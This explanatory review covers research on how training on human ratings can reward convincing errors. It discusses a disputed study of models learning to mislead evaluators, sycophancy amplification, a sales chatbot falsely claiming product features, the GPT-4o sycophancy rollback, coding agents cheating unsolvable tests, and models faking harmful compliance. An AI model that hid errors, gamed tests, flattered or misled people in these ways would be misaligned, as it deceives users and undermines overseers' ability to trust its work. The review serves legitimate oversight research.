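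In a similar example, the ratings are enough to work out what each outcome is worth. An agent installs the programming language Python and then may install NumPy, a library for numerical work, with a log that records only errors. An empty log means either that NumPy installed without trouble or that the agent skipped it. The ratings of other runs, where it is clear what happened, together determine the value of skipping NumPy. The value of installing it without trouble can then be calculated from the rating of the empty log.

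In simulations of four cases, a learner that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since some ambiguity remained. In the fourth case, the CUDA installation at even odds, the agent still hid its errors. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in modelling the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. When there is ambiguity, some of the return functions that fit the ratings can lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

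### Not seeing and not understanding

A rater can also see all the facts and still not understand them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish this problem from a lack of access to the facts. A rater who sees only a log lacks access to the full record, while a rater who reads every line of an attempted mathematical proof may still be unable to tell whether it is correct. A fuller log would help the first rater, but it would do little for the chief executive who approved the login change, because someone who cannot program would not spot a race condition in the code.

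The 2024 theorem covers more of this second problem than its examples suggest. Its only condition on the rater's belief is that the probabilities sum to one, so it still applies when the rater sees the entire record but mistakes it for a different one. For example, someone who reads a program with a security hole and thinks it is safe will rate it as they would a safe program, and the same proof applies.

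This is a strained description of the person, though. The reader knows which lines are on the screen but is mistaken about what they do. People also don't carry around probabilities for every possible sequence of states. Both papers acknowledge this problem, which matters for any developer who wants to use the rater's beliefs to correct the ratings, because the developer would have to write those beliefs down.

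Two newer papers treat the causes of error more broadly. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) includes limited time and capacity among the reasons an evaluator has only a partial observation, and defines the evaluation error as J_obs − J, the same gap as in the theorem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) does not depend on the cause. In its model, an agent answers questions and earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if the agent's best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will think. On those questions, the agent's optimal policy is to give the evaluator's answer. This is the human simulator from the SmartVault example, and it appears whether the evaluator saw a doctored video or misread an accurate one. The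 agent must be able to predict the mistake, so random slips do not count.

### Using the rater's beliefs to correct the ratings

Lang and Forré replace beliefs about whole records with beliefs about *features*, the general properties a person cares about. In their code example, the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Each record has true feature strengths λ, the rater believes they are ε, and a list of weights R gives the value of each feature. The true return is the weighted sum ⟨λ, R⟩, and the rater's score is ⟨ε, R⟩. The model can now represent misunderstanding, because ε can differ from λ even when the rater has seen everything.

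A rater may overlook a vulnerability in a valid program. If the rater never recognises a vulnerability in any program, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as one that punishes them.

The remedy is to add one program whose vulnerability the rater does notice. Suppose the rater adds 5 points for validity and subtracts 8 for a vulnerability they notice. They give 5 to the program whose flaw they missed and −3 to an otherwise identical program whose flaw is in plain view. From the difference, a developer can infer that a vulnerability has a weight of −8. If the developer knows that the rater missed the flaw in the first program, they can then correct its score from 5 to −3, whereas standard RLHF would keep the 5.

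The rater therefore does not have to understand every output, but the observations have to be varied enough. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ratings leave no ambiguity in the return. One sufficient condition is that the true features of every possible record are a linear combination of features that the rater believes in for some observation. In practice, the rater must at least sometimes recognise every kind of flaw that can occur. This demands much less than perfect judgement, but a policy that knows more than any person might produce flaws that no rater has ever recognised.

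Nobody has a list of a rater's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model instead. A developer would take a version of the model that shares the rater's blind spots, run it on whatever the rater saw, and fit a linear function from its internal activations to the ratings. This function would capture what the rater values. The developer would then apply it to the activations of the full-strength model as it reads the complete record, so that the resulting ratings also reflect the facts the rater missed.

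If the rater's only problem is missing information, the developer can use a single model, showing it only what the rater saw while fitting it to the ratings, and the whole record afterwards. This is a small change to ordinary RLHF, in which the reward model may read material that the rater never saw and learn to associate it with the wrong score.

Failures of understanding are harder to reproduce. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable checkpoint from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model told to imitate a person may change its answers while its internal activations still represent the flaw the person would miss, and the correction would then fail. The paper is theoretical and does not test any of these options.

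## A disputed experiment: does training on ratings make models mislead people?

The theorem of Lang and colleagues doesn't establish how much damage to expect in practice. Measuring that requires trained language models, tasks with known answers and people to judge the outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such a study, with about 150 hours of human evaluation. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. Three other researchers later reran part of the training and attributed much of the effect to bugs.

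In many earlier studies of misleading models, researchers caused the behaviour deliberately by telling a model to deceive, training it on harmful examples or designing a reward for it to exploit. Wen and colleagues call the result *intended sophistry*. They were looking for *unintended sophistry*, which arises when developers follow ordinary practice and the reward is flawed only because human judgement is flawed. The later dispute is largely about whether Wen and colleagues' training met these conditions.

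### Tasks, models and rewards

The reading task used questions from QuALITY about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. For each question, the team kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. The programming task used algorithmic problems from APPS, which have an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

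Wen and colleagues started with small models of about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. For reading, they tried two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, which an earlier study of debate had collected. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

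For programming, the team had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so no person rated programs during training. Instead, the team used a rule that imitated human evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 to the rest. These rewards correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

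### More approval without more right answers

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. On the reading task, 35 evaluators (mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students) had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The team had screened out careless applicants and paid more for correct judgments.

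| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in false positives as 24.1% and 18.3%. These are percentage-point increases, from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. In relative terms, the evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often than before in both cases.

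Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes a clean comparison for the reading task because each question has two options. A model that is wrong both times has picked the same wrong answer, so only its argument has changed.

The other columns show whether the extra approvals went to right or wrong outputs. Accuracy barely changed, so the evaluators' error rate would fall if they approved more right outputs and rise if they approved more wrong ones. In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the earlier formula, q rose while p and a stayed roughly the same. When the reward came from judgements of arguments, errors rose much more than approval did, so the evaluators must also have rejected more right answers than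 before. They were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. The evaluators did not become lazy either. They used their full three minutes on reading comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). However, three minutes is far too short to read 4,000 words, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or greater skill would have protected their evaluators.

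### How wrong outputs got through

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The untrained model gave a loose, general argument for a wrong answer. The trained model chose the same answer and backed it with what looked like quotations from the passage, which named economists and gave figures in the billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

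Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model stuck to its answer, picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support it, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators devised, although it had never seen those tests. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but an evaluator could find the mistake because it was in a short, separate function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on their own tests, and the program passed them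 all. The trained model also avoided lines of code that evaluators had learned to look for, such as ones that might read past the end of a list.

These examples fit the prediction that training removes the errors raters catch and leaves the ones they miss. But they don't establish why the models changed, and the critics have another explanation.

### What the models could not see

Wen and colleagues presented their paper in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In 2026, the conference's blog track published a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The critics agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train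 on annotators' ratings, as in standard RLHF.

They had set out to extend the experiment. Using the original code, they reproduced the basic pattern on the reading task, with reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then found that a trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, and that the favored letter was A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

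The cause appeared to be the code that prepared the passages, which cut them to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, but it chose the right answer from the full passage more than 90% of the time.

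The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage. It therefore could not check quotations, and it could judge an answer only by how plausible the argument sounded. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper never discusses the missing passage or mentions that the code shortened the passages.

This changes how to interpret the finding that accuracy did not improve. In the run with chatbot preferences, accuracy on two-option questions was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, so the policy was guessing throughout. It had to choose an answer and could not reply that the text was insufficient, so making a better argument was almost the only way to earn more reward.

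Wen and colleagues had also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and false positives rose much less than in the main experiment. The team concluded that imperfect rewards teach models to exploit human weaknesses. The result does show that their training algorithm could improve accuracy. But a reward based on the answer key also supplies the facts that the reward model lacked, so the result fits the critics' explanation equally well.

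The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code shortened the 30% to 35% of problem descriptions that were longer than 384 tokens, and it also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Such a limit encourages dense code even when there is no human rater to mislead. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the loss of readability, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect on this task.

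### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues repaired the version of the reading task that used the chatbot-preference reward in three ways. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at once, with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered and the reward model received detailed instructions for judging the argument. These instructions describe a system that marks whether each quotation has been verified against the passage.

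With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy reached about 70%. The critique is inconsistent about the starting accuracy, reporting a rise from 49% to 72% in one passage and from 36% to 70% in another. Either way, the policy learned to answer questions that the original policy could only guess at.

To find out which change mattered, the team ran an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model.

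| Run | Access to the passage | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | A fragment for the policy, none for the reward model | Llama 2, old prompts | About 50% | Yes |
| Ablation | A fragment for the policy, none for the reward model | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Near chance | No |
| Full repair | Complete for both | Llama 3.1, new prompts | 70–72% | No |

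The last two rows show that access to the passage made a large difference to accuracy. The ablation counts against a stronger claim in the critique, that missing information caused all of the *reward hacking* (earning more reward without doing the intended task better). When Chandna and colleagues took the information away again, the hacking did not return. The newer model or modest changes to the prompts were enough to prevent it, but the team did not test these separately. They regard this as further evidence that the original result is fragile.

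A fourth run, with Llama 2 and complete passages, would show whether the complete passages alone could have prevented the hacking. The average passage is too long for Llama 2, so this run was not possible on most of the dataset.

The ablation also used a narrow definition of reward hacking that required accuracy to fall. This excludes a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance, even though that policy has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues would still count this as sophistry, because they looked for approval rising out of proportion to correctness.

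Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three original set-ups, because each run occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They also did not repeat the human evaluation. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people, so a run without reward hacking should not produce a policy that misleads people. This is plausible, but without a human evaluation, the repaired policy's false positive rate is unknown. The policy still gave wrong answers almost 30% of the time, and people might have found its arguments for those answers more convincing than before.

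### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025, saying that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. The experiment was a *model organism*, a system researchers build to study a problem under controlled conditions, and they wanted to study flawed supervision. They had not instructed the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, so they still describe the behaviour as unintended. They add that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

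They also defended the realism of the set-up. Hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a person who doesn't have time to check every claim against a long article, and debate researchers have likewise hidden passages from judges. They defended shortening the passages on the grounds that popular training software often truncates its inputs, and that many companies may not be able to afford longer ones, although leading developers may.

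The argument about raters is partly right. Many real raters do not read the sources, and a reward model fitted to their choices will have the same weakness. But a rater with three minutes can check a suspicious quotation by searching the article, while the reward model had no article. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the debate study that supplied the human judgements also gave its judges other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, an opponent arguing for the other answer.

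The reply is less convincing about the text the policy was shown. A developer who wants correct answers about a text has good reason to let the model read it, and truncation that makes most questions unanswerable would be a fault in a commercial system even if it is common. Describing the experiment as a model organism also fits poorly with the original paper, which contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with the artificial methods of earlier work.

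### What survives

Neither side disputes that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Other experiments have measured related effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), for example, found more misleading language after RLHF. The critique also does not overturn the human study's result. Wen and colleagues trained models on flawed rewards, and people who had the passage or could run the program then accepted more wrong outputs. The models had learned their behaviour from an automatic reward, and it carried over to human evaluators who had taken no part in the training.

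The size of the effect in an ordinary pipeline remains unknown. The increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points come from small models trained under unusual restrictions, so they are not suitable estimates for commercial chatbots. The reading result is the weaker of the two, because its most serious fault removed the evidence needed to answer. The programming result has held up better, but its reward came from an imitation of human raters, and no study discussed here has rerun it with the faults fixed. Fluri has since co-written a broader appeal for caution, *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies attributing human-like misbehaviour to AI need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

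The reading task also differs from the case that worries researchers most, in which the model knows more than its overseer. Here the policy usually did not know the answer, and the human evaluators could read far more of the passage than it could. It learned to argue convincingly for guesses. An overseer with all of the policy's knowledge still would not have known which answer was right, but would have known that the policy had no basis for its confidence.

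The repair worked by giving the policy and the reward model evidence that both had lacked. This suggests that a developer who finds such a gap should first try to show the overseer the missing material. The result provides little evidence about overseers who have all the material but cannot understand it, because an ordinary reader with enough time can answer QuALITY questions, and a modest language model could judge the answers once it had the text.

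The programming task comes closer to a failure of understanding, because the evaluators could see the whole program and still missed the faults. Even there, it is unclear whether the model had information the evaluators lacked. Wen and colleagues tried to detect its wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. The probe may have measured the wrong signal, or the model may have had no internal representation of the faults.

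## Other signs that ratings reward convincing errors

A rater may approve a wrong output because they lack a fact that would have changed their rating. For example, a customer might thank a shop assistant for a false claim about a television, but would not if they knew what the assistant knew. A rater may also have the facts and like the wrong output anyway, as when an author enjoys praise for a chapter they know is weak. Only the first case is a failure of informed oversight, because more information would not change the author's reaction.

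Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did not establish whether the model had knowledge its evaluators lacked. Other evidence helps answer this question, although some of it has little to do with human raters.

### A taste for agreement

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with what a user believes even when the belief is false. If a user asked for the capital of Australia and added that it was probably Sydney, a sycophantic model would agree. Sycophancy often increases after preference training, the stage meant to improve a model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias in raters' choices can cause this increase.

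Take a prompt x that contains a false belief. Some responses endorse the belief and others correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsement y₁ and a correction y₀ can teach the reward model to prefer one kind to the other. The bias on that prompt is the average log odds that raters choose the endorsement:

$$\text{bias}(x) = E\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

If the choices follow the logistic formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the average log odds of raters choosing an endorsement over a correction equals the average reward of endorsements minus that of corrections. The kind that wins more often can still have the lower average reward. Suppose raters compare one endorsement with ten corrections. They choose the endorsement 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally good.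 The endorsement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log odds is about −0.1, so corrections have a slightly higher average reward.

Reinforcement learning then acts on the reward. The ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective takes the starting policy and multiplies the probability of each response by e^{ηr}, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the reward and η is the inverse of the penalty weight β, so a larger η means stronger optimisation. Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that endorse the belief, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^{ηr} over endorsements and corrections. Training changes the share of endorsements by

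$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

In an invented example, every endorsement earns a reward of 1 and every correction earns 0, which corresponds to raters choosing the endorsement 73% of the time. A policy that starts by endorsing the belief in 30% of its responses rises to 54% when η is 1 and to 76% when η is 2. A policy that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7% when η is 1, so a model that already corrects the belief almost every time changes little. When optimisation is strong, the highest-scoring responses dominate m₁ and m₀, so a few very attractive endorsements can raise the endorsement rate even if endorsements score lower on average.

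To measure how often rewards favour agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then drew N responses from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell where it favoured correction. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the starting version.

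These tests support the claim that the reward affects the model's behaviour. They do not measure raters' judgments directly, so a reward that favours flattery might also come from a reward model that learned the raters' preferences badly. On most prompts the correction received the higher reward, so ratings do not always encourage flattery.

The bias could come from raters who share the user's misconception and choose the endorsement because it looks correct. These raters would choose differently if they learned the truth. It could also come from raters who know the belief is false but find the agreeable response kinder. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to prefer responses matching a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. This suggests that the bias comes at least partly from a taste for agreement.

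Shapira and colleagues propose a test of how much shared misconceptions matter, though they did not run it. If these misconceptions matter a lot, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, because that person holds the belief in question. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 worked this way, while InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated responses to prompts that customers had written.

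It also derives the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each endorsement. In the invented example with η equal to 1, subtracting 1 would hold the rate at 30%. But the penalty applies only to prompts whose implied belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false, and a misinformed rater doesn't.

### A sales assistant that knows more than the customer

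A shopping experiment separates knowledge from taste more clearly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop where a chatbot could read a table of each product's features. The customer needed a specific feature, such as 8K resolution, but could see at most the prices.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, rated the training conversations instead of people. It played the customer and chose between two chatbots, and the researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of these choices. In a check of ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the majority made the same choice as the model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out disagreement in others.

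*Machine Bullshit* takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The study compared the language of models before and after training, using the shop, 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of AI assistant, and political questions.

| Kind of misleading language | What it means | Increase in the shop | Increase with other assistants | Increase on political questions |
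|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving things out | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague phrases that avoid a commitment | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

After training, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. Misleading language increased much more in the shop, where the training took place, than elsewhere.

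Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the misleading language, and its labels are rough. In two checks with 1,500 participants in total, they matched the majority's judgement 70% to 90% of the time, and the participants often disagreed with each other about what counted as misleading.

Claims about product features are easier to check, because the table gives the truth. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature unspecified, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions to estimate what they took to be true. Training reduced the accuracy of these estimates less than that of the models' statements, so confusion about the products does not explain most of the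 change.

If the product lacks the feature, the chatbot knows more than the customer because only the chatbot can read the table. If the feature is unspecified, the chatbot doesn't know the answer either. The only thing the customer is missing then is that the chatbot is guessing, as in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

Paltering also became more harmful to customers. In a statistical model of their decisions, it was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. On this scale, buying a product without the required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. Every statement in a paltering answer may be true, so a customer who checks each one will still miss the omission.

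Liang and colleagues also tried to close the gap. They simulated what happened after each purchase and showed the result to the model playing the customer before it gave feedback. They then asked 200 people to shop with chatbots trained with or without this step. Participants rated the service right after the conversation. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

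| When the simulated customer gave feedback in training | People's first rating (1 to 5) | Their second rating | Average value of their decisions | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After seeing the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have no reason to prefer either one. The simulated customer had the same requirements and tastes in both training runs, and only its information changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the chatbot learned to mislead because the customer was missing a fact, not because it liked exaggeration.

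The remedy was unusually easy to apply, though, because the researchers had written the product tables themselves and anyone can understand that a television lacks an 8K screen. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI's own model of the world can supply the simulation, as long as nothing the chatbot tells the customer affects the simulation. This condition removes the chatbot's incentive to distort expectations, but errors in the simulated outcomes would still produce bad feedback.

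Misleading language has causes other than ratings. *Machine Bullshit* reports that GPT-4o-mini, with no further training, made 26.1% more unverified claims when its prompt asked it to serve both a user and an institution whose interests conflicted.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, feedback from users contributed to a similar problem in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

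OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the buttons contributed.

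Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which suggested that the small group of users who received the new version liked it. Automated evaluations also looked good, although none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who had talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

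This is a practical example of ratings failing to reveal a problem they helped create. The testers' impressions, which were not part of the ratings, were a better warning. Users also noticed the problem, and their feedback in the two days after the release helped persuade OpenAI to act.

Paid annotators compare responses according to written guidelines, often for prompts somebody else wrote. Users who give a thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions, about their own plans and feelings, and nobody asks them to check whether the answer is right. Shapira and colleagues would expect more bias from people who rate replies to their own prompts. OpenAI did not describe its primary reward signal. If it included annotators' ratings, those ratings may have helped to restrain the model, so the episode does not show that paid annotation makes models sycophantic.

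Most of the failure looks like a matter of taste. The expert testers noticed something wrong by using the model, without access to any hidden fact. They also judged it by the standards OpenAI had set for its models, while a user pressing a button may only have been expressing pleasure. Users did lack some information. A user sees one conversation, so they cannot tell that the same model praises everyone's business plan, and they don't yet know how an impulsive decision will turn out. But the model may not have known these things any better than the user did.

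### Coding agents that cheat

Developers also publish *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic gives its Claude models coding tasks that have no honest solution and counts how often they try to cheat the tests. It then repeats the tasks with an instruction not to cheat. The technology site All Things How reports the results for Claude Opus 4.7, and the online summary *Reward Hacking* gives those for Claude Mythos Preview.

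| Model | Cheating rate by default | Cheating rate when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

*Reward Hacking* also lists subtler behaviors, such as reinterpreting a problem without saying so, making up input data and citing sources the model had not consulted. A person who read only the finished work could easily miss all of these. Someone who wanted a working program would be unlikely to approve if they found out, which makes these behaviors similar to the chatbot's false claims about televisions.

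However, human ratings may not be the cause. Developers also train coding models on automatic tests, which check whether the code works without a human rater. A model that learns to pass these tests with a trick has exploited a gap in them. Shapira and colleagues likewise treat a reward for the wrong behaviour as a specification mistake when it comes from unit tests or a proof checker, but they say a reward model that favours agreement may be accurately reproducing its raters' preferences.

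The test program can still miss information that an overseer needs. It records that the code passed, but not that the model wrote code to recognise the test. Opus 4.7 cheated far less when told not to, so its default rate was not due to an inability to do otherwise. A reward that depends only on passing the test does not discourage cheating.

Cheating rates also vary too much between models for cheating to be an unavoidable product of training. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported how often its models went beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. The rate was 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The announcement does not attribute the improvement to better human ratings, and changes to automatic rewards could have had the same effect.

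### No consistent rise in faking

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested whether preference training affects deception and did not find an effect. The researchers gave models harmful requests and an explicit choice to refuse, comply, or fake compliance with an answer that sounded dangerous but contained deliberate flaws. They compared models that had learned only from example answers with versions of the same models after direct preference optimization.

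On average, the models faked 3.0% of their answers before preference training and 2.6% afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the five pairs of models, faking rose from 0.6% to 8.0% in one, fell from 7.1% to 4.9% in another and from 7.2% to zero in a third, and stayed at zero in the other two.

This result counts against the idea that preference training makes models more deceptive in general, but it is weaker evidence about convincing errors in ordinary answers. A comparison of only five pairs could easily miss a moderate effect, and the models were choosing whether to deceive a malicious user, which can serve the developer's aim of preventing harm. The researchers also found no relationship between a model's faking rate and its tendency to lie in a separate honesty test, so a training method could increase one kind of dishonesty without changing another.

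When the researchers told models to fake harmful answers, more capable models produced more convincing fakes. Automated judges, including some that ran on GPT-5-mini, regularly scored the fakes as genuinely harmful. An overseer who cannot tell a working chemical recipe from a subtly broken one has a knowledge gap, regardless of what caused the model to write the broken one.

The missing information was sometimes detectable inside the model. The researchers used maths problems with harmful-sounding stories, so that they could check the answers, and told the models to answer dishonestly. A probe reading the activations of QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 96%. The score was about 10% for a related model with four billion parameters, which had given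 very few deliberately wrong answers. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, obtained a near-chance result on wrong programs, but their model had not been told to deceive.

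## How far better human raters can close the gap

Many of the raters in these experiments lacked the time or facts they needed. A developer might therefore try to improve the human raters before turning to models for help. How well this works depends on what the raters lack.

| What the rater lacks | Remedy | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and time | Longer sessions, fewer items | Fewer labels for the same money |
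| Evidence | Source documents, logs, results | Finding the right material and reading it |
| Expertise | Specialists | High pay, and a limited supply of people |
| Unbiased judgement | Training and panels | Several people for each label |
| Concepts that no human has | None | – |

### Attention, time and unstable preferences

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how closely raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. Another page then showed them the response they had picked and asked them to justify it. On one trial in five, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead. The raters missed 91% of these 200 swaps, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

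The experiment tests memory of a choice more than the choice itself. The justification page showed only one response, so raters couldn't compare the two again, and an ordinary pipeline would have recorded the original choice. Still, the result means a developer can't confirm a rating by asking the rater to explain it. People's justifications for swapped responses were as long as their genuine ones and took about the same time to write.

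Wu also measured how much damage bad labels do by flipping some of the labels in the training data. Flipping about 16% at random halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses in a small reward model, while a larger one took about 33%. Reward models are usually checked by how often they rank a pair the way the human did, and flipping 10% of the labels lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Flipping the closest 30% of comparisons did far more harm than flipping the clearest 30%. This matters because a hurried rater is probably most likely to make mistakes on the close ones.

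A careful rater may also have no stable preference to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

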